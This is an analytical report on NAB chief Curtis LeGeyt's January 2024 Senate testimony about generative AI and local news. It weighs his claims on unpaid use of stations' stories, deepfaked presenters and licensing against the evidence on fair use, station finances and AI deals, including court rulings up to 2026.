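# Curtis LeGeyt's January 2024 Senate testimony on AI and journalism

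## The hearing and the broadcasters' three complaints

On 10 January 2024 Curtis LeGeyt, president and chief executive of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), told a US Senate subcommittee that generative AI endangered local television and radio news. Generative AI software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learns patterns from large collections of existing material and uses them to produce text, images, audio or video. LeGeyt said that AI companies were using stations' reporting without permission or payment, that people were using AI to impersonate trusted presenters, and that newsrooms were spending more and more effort telling real footage from fake.

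NAB lobbies in Washington for American television and radio. It represents the national broadcast networks and thousands of local stations, which anyone with an aerial can receive free. In February 2026 LeGeyt appeared before a different Senate committee to oppose the federal rule that stops any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of the country's households. He argued that stations need to merge and grow to pay for local journalism, the Indianapolis radio station WIBC reported. NAB regularly cites the cost of local reporting, and LeGeyt has used this argument for requests that have little to do with AI. That is a reason to check the figures, though not to disbelieve the argument.

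The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the 2024 hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The committee's official hearing page, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses besides LeGeyt. Roger Lynch ran Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker, Vogue and Wired, and wanted Congress to make AI companies pay for publishers' work. Danielle Coffey led the News/Media Alliance, a trade association that represents more than 2,200 news, magazine and digital publishers, according to *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024). Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, dissented. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), he asked whether AI should have the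 same "right to read" and learn that journalists enjoy.

The hearing took place when it did partly because the New York Times had sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft two weeks earlier, on 27 December 2023. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had built a competing product out of its articles. Time called this the highest-profile of many copyright cases against AI developers. But Blumenthal and Hawley had taken up the subject before the lawsuit. In September 2023 they issued an outline for AI legislation that Blumenthal said would get newspapers and broadcasters credit "financially and publicly" for the material AI companies use, according to Roll Call's *AI chatbots should pay for news, bipartisan Senate group says* (2024).

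Blumenthal also thought that Congress had been too slow to regulate earlier technology, at the expense of local news. Time reported that, according to researchers at Northwestern University, nearly one in three American newspapers had disappeared since 2005, and the number of newspaper journalists had fallen by nearly two-thirds. Those figures cover print, but LeGeyt (2024), in *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, told the same senators that his members' stations were producing a record amount of local news.

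### The terms

AI can use a news story at more than one stage, and each stage raises different legal questions. Schumer (2023), then majority leader, gave *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* at a forum for senators six weeks before the hearing. He distinguished the copyright issue over what goes into AI systems from the one over what comes out. Training is the stage at which a model learns from existing works, before anyone uses it. Output is what an AI system produces for a user, and it may repeat or summarise a news story. Output that reproduces an existing work word for word, or nearly so, is usually called regurgitation. LeGeyt often said that AI bots had "ingested and regurgitated" broadcasters' stories, which treats the two stages as one, although a model can train on a story and never reproduce it.

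A chatbot can also draw on a story it wasn't trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system looks up current web pages when the user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so news of a council vote this morning can appear in an answer this afternoon. Lynch explained why publishers dislike this method in his testimony, reproduced in full in InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*. A search engine shows a snippet and a link, and the reader has to click to get the rest. A chatbot using retrieval gives the reader a complete answer and takes follow-up questions, all without a visit to the publisher's site.

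Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of an original work. In news it covers the wording, photographs and footage, but not the facts. A licence is permission from the copyright owner to use a work, usually for payment. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without that permission. It protects "transformative" work, which Tobitt (2024) defines in the Press Gazette article *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate* as work that adds something new and does not stand in for the original. OpenAI maintained that its use of publishers' content was fair use. If that is right, OpenAI needs no licence for that use and owes the stations nothing for it under copyright law.

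A deepfake is video, audio or an image, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Blumenthal had demonstrated one in May 2023, when he opened a Senate hearing on AI with a recorded statement that sounded like him, then revealed that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced it (Connecticut Public, 2023).

### What LeGeyt complained of

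The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) released LeGeyt's opening remarks on the day of the hearing in *NAB President and CEO Curtis LeGeyt to Testify on AI’s Impact* (2024). In them, he lists three "significant risks".

LeGeyt's first complaint was the unauthorised use of news content. He argued that stations lose money because AI companies pay them nothing for material that was expensive to gather, which leaves them less to reinvest in reporting. He said this use also harms trust, because a station that has no say over how an AI system uses its stories cannot stop the system from mixing them with unverified material. His example was a chatbot that had answered a request for local news with near-copies of a West Virginia station's stories. A licence fee would make up for the lost money, but a chatbot could still garble a station's stories unless the contract also set terms for how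 the AI company used them.

LeGeyt's next complaint was the misuse of presenters' likenesses. People had used AI to make news anchors appear to voice racist abuse and a well-known journalist appear to advertise products, and LeGeyt warned of misinformation and fraud. He wanted senators to deal with this "in balance with the First Amendment", the constitutional protection for speech and the press, on which broadcasters rely.

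The last risk was the growing burden of telling real footage from fake. LeGeyt said that one network reviewed thousands of videos of the 7 October 2023 attacks on Israel and found that only a tenth were authentic and usable. In response to this burden, broadcasters had spent money on new operations to check footage.

Different parties are responsible for different complaints. AI companies decide what their models train on and which pages their chatbots consult. The people who forge a presenter's face or pass off a fake war video mostly don't work for those companies, though they may use their tools. Paying stations for their news would not reduce the number of fakes. But LeGeyt could argue, as he had six weeks earlier, that the cost of checking for fakes makes fair payment more urgent.

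LeGeyt's written testimony, which is much longer than his speech, discusses trust before the unpaid use of news, whereas the speech led with unpaid use. He also wrote that a "lack of attribution" in AI answers makes it hard to distinguish genuine broadcast content from unvetted AI material. In the speech he used almost the same sentence but blamed deepfakes. These are separate problems, because a chatbot that named its sources would fix the lack of attribution but would not make a forged video any less convincing.

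### The AI that stations wanted

LeGeyt did not come to the Senate as an opponent of the technology. "When AI can help these local journalists – real people – perform their jobs", he said, broadcasters welcome it. The written testimony has the fullest list of such uses:

- One broadcaster was piloting a tool that goes through the hundreds of emails and social media posts a station receives each day and recommends which tips to pursue. It takes account of the station's coverage priorities and of audience data, and journalists verify what it finds.
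- A broadcast group was looking into quick translation of its stories into Spanish and other languages.
- Another broadcaster was exploring the conversion of broadcast scripts, which its own journalists had written, into articles for the station's website.
- Some stations already used AI to help script commercials and to write first drafts for a human to review.

Most of this was still at the trial stage. LeGeyt said in the speech that broadcasters "are using AI to translate their stories", but in the written version he said only that one group was considering it.

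LeGeyt's three risks do not include the loss of journalists' jobs, although Blumenthal spoke at the hearing of "legitimate fears that AI will directly replace journalists". When Hawley asked about it afterwards in a written question, LeGeyt (2024) replied in *Questions for the Record* that AI models "will never replace the difficult work done by live journalists". He argued that efficiencies let stations put more of their resources into newsgathering. That may be true, but newsrooms also pay people to turn scripts into web articles and write first drafts, and he offered no figures on what stations had done with the time they saved.

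### An argument from November

Little of the case was new in January. Anna Chauvet, NAB's vice president of public policy, had raised the unpaid use of broadcasters' content at a US Copyright Office listening session in May 2023, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *Spotlighting Role of Local Broadcasting with Rise of Generative AI*. LeGeyt had set out most of it on 29 November 2023, at the seventh of nine AI Insight Forums. Schumer and three colleagues held these closed-door sessions so that industry figures and other experts could advise senators on AI. Coffey also took part in the November session.

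*Written Statement for the AI Insight Forum* (LeGeyt, 2023) had already included the examples of the West Virginia station, the doctored clip of the two anchors and the network that could use only a tenth of its videos. The January testimony repeats whole passages from it almost word for word, including the one on missing attribution.

In January, LeGeyt added two more stations whose stories had turned up in AI products, and the journalist whose likeness had appeared in false advertisements. He also listed more welcome uses of AI than in November, when he had mentioned only commercials and first drafts. A larger change was political. In November he had named no pending bill and had not mentioned "Big Tech". In January he presented AI as a continuation of the long dispute between news organisations and the large online platforms, and he praised two legislative proposals, one on joint bargaining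 with those platforms and one on digital replicas of people.

In November LeGeyt had described how the owner of the station in the doctored clip first sent takedown notices under copyright law, then had to sue a platform to get the video removed. He had concluded that "the underlying AI technology must be held accountable". His January testimony also left out the notices and that demand, and he gave no reason. This left the platform that carried the video as the only company at fault in his account.

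### Questions from the senators

Eleven senators took part in the hearing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), which paraphrases the exchanges. Blumenthal asked how the big technology companies affected news organisations' finances. LeGeyt answered that these companies had seriously harmed the market for local journalism and that secrecy about how AI companies use material was making the harm worse.

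When Hawley asked about deepfakes, LeGeyt called the issue "existential for local news" and for democracy, though he added that some uses of the technology are legitimate expression. Barrett Media's *NAB CEO Curtis LeGeyt* gives his answer at length. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether paying for content was practical and whether it needed a new law. LeGeyt pointed to stations' long experience of licensing their programmes to cable and satellite companies, and said talk of legislation was "premature".

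Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked how people's news habits would change. According to Akin Gump's summary, the witnesses gave three different forecasts. Coffey expected readers to settle for AI summaries and stop visiting the original stories. LeGeyt expected confusion, with deepfakes and misused stories damaging trust in local stations. Jarvis thought consumers might at first distrust AI-generated content because it was unreliable. If he was right, chatbots' mistakes might even send some people back to the stations they already knew. Under LeGeyt's forecast, stations would lose trust along with chatbots, and under Coffey's, they would lose their audience even when chatbots got the story right.

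## Does unpaid use of broadcast news weaken local reporting?

LeGeyt's argument about money has four steps:

1. AI systems reproduce local stations' stories.
2. AI companies pay the stations nothing for them.
3. The lost income, together with the extra cost of vetting stories and footage, leaves stations less to spend on local news.
4. Communities suffer.

LeGeyt had examples of the copying, and he could speak from his members' experience about the lack of payment. He had much weaker evidence that this had cost any newsroom money. He offered figures on the cost of producing news and an estimate of what broadcasters lose to Google's search engine and Facebook, but neither measures an effect of AI.

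### Three stations' stories

LeGeyt said that in the two weeks before the hearing, KFVS-TV in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, had begun to notice its stories and graphics appearing regularly on a "well-known AI-powered news aggregation app", often with no credit. A Southern California broadcaster he did not name had found an AI tool answering users' questions with the broadcaster's headlines and stories, without credit or links. He also said that when someone asked a well-known generative AI system for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, it produced stories copied nearly word for word from the website of WTAP-TV, a Gray Television station there.

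All three examples concern output and don't show that anyone trained a model on the stations' work, though LeGeyt believed that AI companies had done so. The Parkersburg request was for the latest news, which suggests retrieval, because a model's training data would not include that week's events. This is a guess, since LeGeyt did not say how old the stories were. The KFVS case may involve very little generation, because an aggregation app can republish a station's graphics and use AI only to choose which stories to show. If the app worked that way, the complaint is about ordinary copying.

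LeGeyt's claims are hard to assess further because he named no AI product, gave no prompt and compared no AI answer with the original story. When Hawley asked him about OpenAI's claim that regurgitation was a "rare bug", LeGeyt replied that members had sent in many reports of it, and gave KFVS as his example. But the number of reports cannot show whether regurgitation is rare without some idea of how many answers the systems gave in total, and LeGeyt himself described the KFVS case as involving a news app.

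Later lawsuits make the copying more believable, though they are also allegations. The Chicago Tribune sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025, alleging that its answers included "verbatim and substantially similar copies" of the newspaper's work, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). Perplexity's lawyers had earlier told the Tribune's owner that the company did not rely on the full text of articles. When CNN sued in May 2026, Perplexity responded, "You can't copyright facts."

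OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT received about a million prompts a week seeking local news, a figure Waldman (2026) quotes in *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman*. Waldman is president of Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for policies to support community journalism. That number of prompts is small compared with the 181 million adults who, by LeGeyt's count, watched broadcast television each month, but ChatGPT is only one of several such products.

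### Who has been paid

In his written answers after the hearing, LeGeyt said that large AI platforms had approached some of his members about licensing, but that he was "not aware of any commercial agreements". He added that in many cases the company had already trained on the broadcaster's material before approaching them.

Many news organisations have signed AI deals since then. Press Gazette lists dozens, including one in which Meta will pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year. CNN and Fox News also have deals with Meta. The list, which runs to the end of May 2026, includes no group of local American stations. Apple named no such group either when it announced on 30 November 2026 that its Siri assistant would use publishers' reporting in its answers. The partners it named included CNN, the BBC, the cable channel Newsmax, and local newspapers such as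 The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. Apple also named Hearst, which owns television stations as well as publications, but did not say whether the stations' stories were part of the deal. Apple's list ends with "many more", so some stations may well be earning money from AI deals that nobody has announced.

Still, AI companies' deals favour large publishers. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the biggest publisher, according to an interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking*. Waldman told senators that AI companies had made no deals with the thousands of small and independent outlets. Schemes that pay by use might suit those outlets better. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Microsoft has been building a marketplace for publishers' content, and that Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share among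 publishers according to how often its browser's users and AI agent draw on their work. A station could join such a scheme without much bargaining power, but it would earn very little if only a few hundred people a week asked about its town.

Even a good deal might not pay for many reporters. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, according to Press Gazette. Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, would have 259 of them under a merger order from the broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2026). Spread across those stations, $5 million comes to about $19,000 each. A deal as large as News Corp's would bring in about $193,000 each, or roughly 6 per cent of the $3 million that LeGeyt said an average station spent on news in a year. These figures are rough, since not every station produces news and AI companies may value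 local video differently from newspaper archives. But they suggest that the sum at stake could be fairly small, even if the stations' complaint about non-payment is entirely justified.

LeGeyt also assumed that stations would spend the money on reporting. An ordinary licence fee goes to the company that owns the station, which can spend it on journalists, debt or dividends. One deal does link payment to local news. OpenAI's agreement with the news site Axios helps pay for Axios to launch in four cities, according to a disclosure in Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

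### The cost of news and the $1.873 billion

LeGeyt told the subcommittee that television stations spent nearly a quarter of their budgets on news between 2013 and 2018, averaging over $3 million a year. WTOP, an all-news radio station in Washington, spent more than $12 million a year on its newsrooms, over a third of it on the digital operation. In November 2023 LeGeyt had cited a lower, more recent television figure of $2.765 million per station in 2019, or just over 20 per cent of budgets. These figures all predate ChatGPT, so while they show that local news is expensive, which nobody at the hearing disputed, they can't show whether AI has made it harder to pay for.

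LeGeyt gave no figure for the added cost of vetting. He attributed that cost to unauthorised use of stations' content, but much of the vetting he described involved other people's fake footage.

In his written answers, LeGeyt cited a "recent report" by BIA Advisory Services, a media research firm, which found that local broadcasters lose $1.873 billion a year by providing content to Google Search and Facebook's News Feed. This was the largest number in his evidence. He offered it as an example of how the big platforms had treated stations in the past, and did not say that it measured AI. The report was nearly three years old when he cited it. The National Association of Broadcasters had paid for it, according to the association's *Study Finds Technology Platforms’ Market Power, Economic Practices Disadvantage Local Broadcast Journalism* (2021), and BIA released it the week station owners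 were lobbying Congress about the platforms.

BIA interviewed executives at broadcast groups and then modelled the practices that it judged to cost them most. BIA Advisory Services (2021) divided the total into three parts:

| Source of the loss | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches that end without a click | $1,289 million | $921.1 million to $1,658 million |
| Stations' stories in Facebook's News Feed | $455 million | $325 million to $585 million |
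| Google ranking local news too low | $128.6 million | $91.9 million to $183.8 million |

The total would be about $1.34 billion if every part were at the bottom of its range, and about $2.43 billion if every part were at the top. BIA's published summary does not give the assumptions behind these figures, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. The $1.873 billion that stations are said to "lose" is BIA's estimate of the value they create for the platforms' users but cannot turn into money themselves. It reflects a view of what stations ought to earn, not a fall in their income.

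The estimate has some bearing on AI. Over two thirds of it comes from searches in which people read what they need on Google's results page and go no further, and AI answers could make such searches more common. This is a reason to expect a loss, but someone would still have to measure it, and the 2021 figure can't be applied to chatbots that did not yet exist.

### More hours of news, less money for it

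LeGeyt's own evidence showed stations producing a record amount of local news. He cited a survey that found weekday local news had risen in a year by 18 minutes on television stations and 21 minutes on radio, and he credited large broadcast groups, which could spread their costs. The decline in local news he warned of in January 2024 had not yet appeared in the measure he chose.

In February 2026, LeGeyt testified against the limit on how many households one company's television stations can reach. He cited a survey from the Radio Television Digital News Association and Syracuse University in which fewer than half of television stations said their local news was profitable, the lowest share since 2010. Many stations had cut their news budgets. LeGeyt had warned of this financial trouble two years earlier, but he did not mention AI in his 2026 written testimony. He blamed the ownership limit,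 the movement of advertising to digital platforms, and streaming services, which by then had nearly half of all television viewing and were buying up the rights to live sports.

The omission doesn't prove that AI does no harm, because the hearing was about ownership, and a lobbyist who wants larger station groups has good reason to emphasize problems that size might solve. Still, LeGeyt was explaining to senators why communities had fewer reporters, and he evidently thought he could do so without mentioning AI.

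His advertising figures support that. LeGeyt included a chart of television stations' advertising revenue in 2000 dollars. Election years bring in extra political advertising, so comparing odd-numbered years is fairer. In the chart, revenue falls from $17.60 billion in 2001 to $10.94 billion in 2021 and $8.97 billion in 2025. About three quarters of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI could have contributed to the later decline, but the chart doesn't show whether it did.

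Chris Ruddy, the chief executive of Newsmax, disputed that there was a crisis. He told the February hearing that the top seven station groups had each earned roughly $500 million or more in 2024 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to TV Technology's *Senate Hearing Witnesses Spar Over Ownership Caps, the Crisis in Local Journalism*. Ruddy had an interest in the dispute, because Newsmax competes with a cable channel that Nexstar owns. His figures are also compatible with the survey, because they cover whole companies in an election year, and a profitable company can have an unprofitable newsroom. Ruddy also said that after Nexstar merged with Tribune, profits surged while the number of employees fell by a quarter in one year. That point is more awkward for LeGeyt because, if it is right, extra income from AI companies might not reach reporters either.

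Waldman, who testified beside them, instead thought the internet was the main cause of the collapse in local news, because it took the advertising. He thought debt-laden mergers and owners who cut reporters had made the collapse worse. By his figures, the United States had about 40 reporters per 100,000 people in 2002 and has 8.2 now. He said about 85 per cent of local advertising goes to non-local companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon. LeGeyt cited the same market report more precisely, saying that local outlets get about 15 per cent of local *digital* advertising and that digital is about 70 per cent of all local advertising. On those numbers, non-local companies take about 60 per cent of all local advertising, which is still a large loss for local outlets.

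Waldman also explained how stations could broadcast more news while reporting less. He asked senators to count local reporters instead of hours, since more hours from fewer reporters would mean "more superficial news". The record output LeGeyt cited is therefore weaker evidence that local reporting is healthy. It is also a poor measure of any harm from AI, because a station can keep its hours up by repeating stories or sharing them with its sister stations long after it has begun cutting staff.

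### Do AI answers keep people away from news sites?

Unlike LeGeyt, Waldman brought up AI in February 2026, calling it "another body blow" to local news. Like Lynch two years earlier, he feared that complete answers would replace visits to the source. He cited a July 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. The study is the most direct evidence for this effect, though it concerns searches in general. Waldman also noted that the Washington Post's search traffic had halved in three years, according to its editors. AI answers spread during that time, but the decline could also reflect changes in Google's rankings or in readers' interest.

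When Penske Media, which publishes Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025, it said that AI summaries appeared in about 20 per cent of the Google results that linked to its sites, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024 because Google was sending fewer visitors. Google replied that AI summaries led people to search more and sent traffic "to a greater diversity of sites", Press Gazette reported. Pew had no stake in the lawsuit, and its finding fits Penske's account better, at least on what happens after a single search.

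None of these measurements covers a local television station. When Hawley asked whether Google, Meta and other social media supplied much of his members' online traffic, LeGeyt called the platforms the gatekeepers of "virtually all traffic on the web" but did not say what share of stations' traffic they supplied. The consultancy PwC studied 218 publishers in 38 countries and, using data from 2021 and 2022, estimated that a click was worth between 6 and 8 cents. At that rate, a station that lost a million visits a year would lose $60,000 to $80,000, or less than 3 per cent of a $3 million news budget. A newspaper that relies on its website for income is at greater risk. Television stations also sell airtime and collect fees from cable and satellite companies, and neither source of income depends directly on clicks.

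### The cost to communities

LeGeyt said that communities would suffer if stations had less to invest in news, but he did not elaborate. Waldman cited studies that link the loss of local news to higher borrowing costs for local government, more corruption and lower voter turnout. Several of them examined newspaper closures, so applying them to television means assuming that the loss of television reporting has similar effects. That assumption is reasonable in the smaller markets where, as LeGeyt wrote in November 2023, a broadcast station is often the only source of local news.

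So far, stations have more often aired another station's newscast than gone without one. The number of television stations producing their own local news fell by 16 in two years, to just under 700, according to figures LeGeyt gave in 2026. The number airing local news made by another station rose by 20 over the same period, to 422.

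## Must AI companies license news, and should Congress say so?

Participants in the hearing often treated two separate questions as one: whether copyright law already makes AI companies pay for news, and whether Congress should pass a new law about it. Someone could think the law already requires a licence and Congress should leave it alone, or that the law requires none and Congress should change it. The witnesses also disagreed about the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA), a bill to let news outlets bargain jointly with large online platforms.

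| Witness | Does current law require a licence? | What should Congress do? |
|---|---|---|
| LeGeyt | Yes, if courts apply it properly | Let the courts go first, but pass the JCPA |
| Lynch | Yes | Declare that commercial generative AI is not fair use |
| Coffey | Yes | Make developers disclose training data, stop them tying AI use to search, pass the JCPA |
| Jarvis | He favoured a broad reading of fair use | Protect the freedom to read and link, reject the JCPA |

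### How fair use applies to news

An AI company needs a licence only if it copies protected material and fair use does not excuse the copying. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative.
2. The nature of the original. Factual works get less protection than fiction.
3. How much of the original the defendant took.
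4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

The fair use argument for training is strongest on the first factor. A developer copies a story to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it predicts words better, and nobody reads that copy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, quotes a technology trade group calling training "among the most clearly transformative uses" a court has had to evaluate. The second factor also helps developers, since news is factual. The third helps publishers, because developers copy whole stories. Judges have sometimes allowed that when the new purpose needed it, as when Google scanned entire books to make them searchable. Most of the argument is about the fourth factor.

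A chatbot's output raises separate fair use questions. A chatbot that gives someone in Parkersburg a near-copy of the local station's story serves the same purpose as the original, uses much of its wording, and leaves the user little reason to visit the station's site. That seems to weigh against fair use on the first, third and fourth factors. But if the chatbot reports the same facts in fresh words, the company may not need a fair use defence, because copyright doesn't cover facts.

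Publishers mainly answered the fair use claim by arguing that AI output replaces their work. Coffey told senators that AI answers compete "in the same market, with the same audience" as the articles they draw on. Lynch went further and said the law was "clear" that a use is not fair when it harms the market for the original. That is too broad, because a hostile review can ruin a book's sales and still be fair use, since it does not substitute for the book. Publishers have to show that people use the AI answer in place of the article.

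Jarvis and Lynch also disagreed about whether training resembles reading. Jarvis thought AI should perhaps have the same right to read and learn as a journalist. In his written answers, Lynch called this "a false analogy", because AI tools often output text plainly derived from what they took in. He had testified that the tools keep "complete copies" of the works they train on, but he dropped "complete" in the written answers. The evidence supports the weaker version. Coffey (2024), in her own written answers, cited a study in which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities extracted some training text word for word. This shows that models retain some passages, but not that they retain everything.

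A simpler problem with the analogy to reading is that copyright restricts copying, and a developer has to copy a newspaper to train on it, while a person can read one without making a copy. Fair use may still excuse the developer's copy, but the right to read doesn't determine whether it does.

### What the courts have decided

No American court had ruled on fair use and generative AI when LeGeyt testified. In June 2025, two federal judges in California did so in the same week, in lawsuits filed by book authors. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but added that training without permission would be illegal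 in many circumstances. Neither decision was based on a model giving users copies of the books, so the rulings are of little help in judging what happened in Parkersburg.

Both judges refused to count the licence fees that authors might have earned from training as harm to their market. They reasoned that an author loses a fee only if the law entitles the author to one, which is what the court has to decide. This weakens LeGeyt's argument about money, which depends heavily on those fees.

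A judge in Delaware had taken the opposite view in February 2025, in a case against the legal research start-up ROSS Intelligence. He held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). ROSS's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for the Westlaw database. The judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

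The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, and had run advertisements comparing the two products.

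Groups on each side thought the ruling mattered beyond legal research. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. But ROSS's tool returned existing passages from opinions rather than generating text, and the ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. A station could argue that a chatbot giving out local news competes with it much as ROSS competed with Westlaw, but that argument is harder to make about training a model that also writes code and plans holidays.

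### The news publishers' case in New York

The New York Times lawsuit, filed two weeks before the hearing, matters most to stations. Courts have since combined it with other publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The news plaintiffs claim rights in 10.8 million works. When Rijo wrote on 2 November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on fair use.

The US government has sided with the companies, telling the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organisations replied that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. OpenAI published a post with extracts from 20 briefs that backed fair use, including the government's, but mentioned none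 on the publishers' side. The post also accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday".

It also left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither party. Wikimedia argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. In a 2025 written question to the law professor Edward Lee, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat and a sponsor of the JCPA, had similarly suggested that news summaries made by scraping sites in real time might fall outside fair use. Lee (2025) replied that courts were already considering the question. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office also considered retrieval less likely than training to be transformative.

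This distinction probably helps stations, because LeGeyt's examples were of output. They are decent evidence that some AI products need a licence for what they show users, but not that a company needs one to train a model.

New York's federal appeals court set its own precedent on licence fees in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought permission through the Copyright Clearance Center. Lynch cited the centre to senators as proof that licensing works. Each AI deal that publishers sign strengthens the argument that a market for licences exists. However, the same court later declined to count lost fees when the use was transformative, so publishers may have to win on the first factor before the deals help them on the fourth.

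### Thousands of cable deals

LeGeyt was unclear about what he wanted Congress to do about copyright. He told Hirono that talk of new legislation was premature, and that current law might be enough if clarified to cover generative AI. But according to Akin Gump, he also told Blumenthal that Congress should clarify when AI companies need licences. Such a clarification by Congress would itself be new legislation. In writing afterwards, LeGeyt called fair use "highly fact-dependent" and said he was hopeful that courts would apply it properly. He may have had reason to be careful, since television newsrooms also rely on fair use when they show other people's footage.

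He argued more firmly that licensing is practical. Technology companies said there were too many owners to deal with. LeGeyt answered that over three decades local television stations had "literally done thousands of deals with cable and satellite systems", according to The Decoder's *AI in journalism*.

Those three decades began in 1992, when Congress passed a law barring cable systems from carrying a commercial station's signal without the station's consent, unless the station chooses guaranteed carriage without payment instead. This right of consent is separate from copyright, so a cable company can't defend carrying the signal as fair use, the defense AI companies make for their use of news stories.

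Congress also made the deals simpler than LeGeyt's account suggests. Cable and satellite companies don't have to negotiate with the owner of every programme on a station, because a compulsory licence lets them carry the programmes for a government-set fee. NextTV's *Senate Judiciary Wades Into STELA* reported that Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee in 2014, recognised that such a licence restricts the ability to negotiate a marketplace deal. The stations also had leverage, because a cable system that loses a station during the football season gets complaints from its subscribers. A chatbot that lost one station's website would be no worse for most users.

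So the analogy shows that stations can license their work on a large scale once the law requires consent, but not that copyright law requires AI companies to get consent. If anything, it supports Lynch, who wanted Congress to create certainty on that point, more than it supports waiting.

LeGeyt told Hirono that radio, too, had managed licensing successfully. American radio stations pay songwriters and music publishers, but AM and FM stations pay nothing to the owners of the recordings they play. NAB opposes a bill that would make them pay. ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) reports that LeGeyt called it "very one-sided" and highly detrimental to radio in July 2026. Broadcasters have long argued that airplay promotes records, much as Google argues that its results send readers to publishers. The cases differ because Congress has never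 given recording owners a right to payment for ordinary radio play. Still, NAB is asking AI companies to pay for the work they use, a principle it resists for its own members.

### Lynch's fix and Condé Nast's deals

In the testimony that InPublishing reproduced, Lynch asked Congress to declare that fair use does not cover commercial generative AI, and that companies need a licence to use copyrighted work with it. He expected the market to handle the licensing, and his model was music. Organisations such as ASCAP and BMI license the work of many songwriters in bulk, so that a small songwriter doesn't have to negotiate with every radio station. Bulk licensing would also suit local broadcasters, which would otherwise have to negotiate with every AI company. But ASCAP and BMI are an odd example of a free market, because both have operated under antitrust settlements with the government since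 1941, and a federal judge can set their rates when negotiations fail.

Lynch's wording would also apply broadly. One of LeGeyt's members was piloting an AI tool that reads the social media posts sent to its newsroom. Other people own the copyright in many of those posts, so the station might need licences for its own tool. Public Knowledge (2024), a group that campaigns for open access to information, warned the subcommittee that any change to fair use would affect all creators, including newsrooms. It thought courts would probably find training to be fair use and could address infringing output under existing law. Jarvis feared that licensing everything would hurt journalists and small open-source projects.

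Lynch's best argument for legislation was that litigation would take too long. He told senators that many media companies would go out of business before the court cases ended, Tobitt reported. He was right that litigation would be slow, as the New York case shows.

Lynch's company, Condé Nast, had received nothing from AI companies in January 2024. That August it signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI, and in 2025 it agreed to let Amazon use its content in a shopping assistant. It also joined other publishers in suing the AI company Cohere in February 2025. Condé Nast got paid without the law Lynch had called necessary, which supports LeGeyt's case for waiting. But it is a large company with famous magazines and the money to sue, and few local stations have comparable advantages.

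### Disclosure, search and disguised bots

Coffey thought using news without a license was already infringement under existing law, so she mostly asked Congress for help enforcing that law. She wanted developers to keep and disclose records of the copyrighted material they train on, since a publisher can't easily sue over copying it can't detect. Radsch (2024), of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, proposed "nutrition labels" listing a model's sources. Disclosure is useful whoever is right about fair use, because a court needs to know what a company copied.

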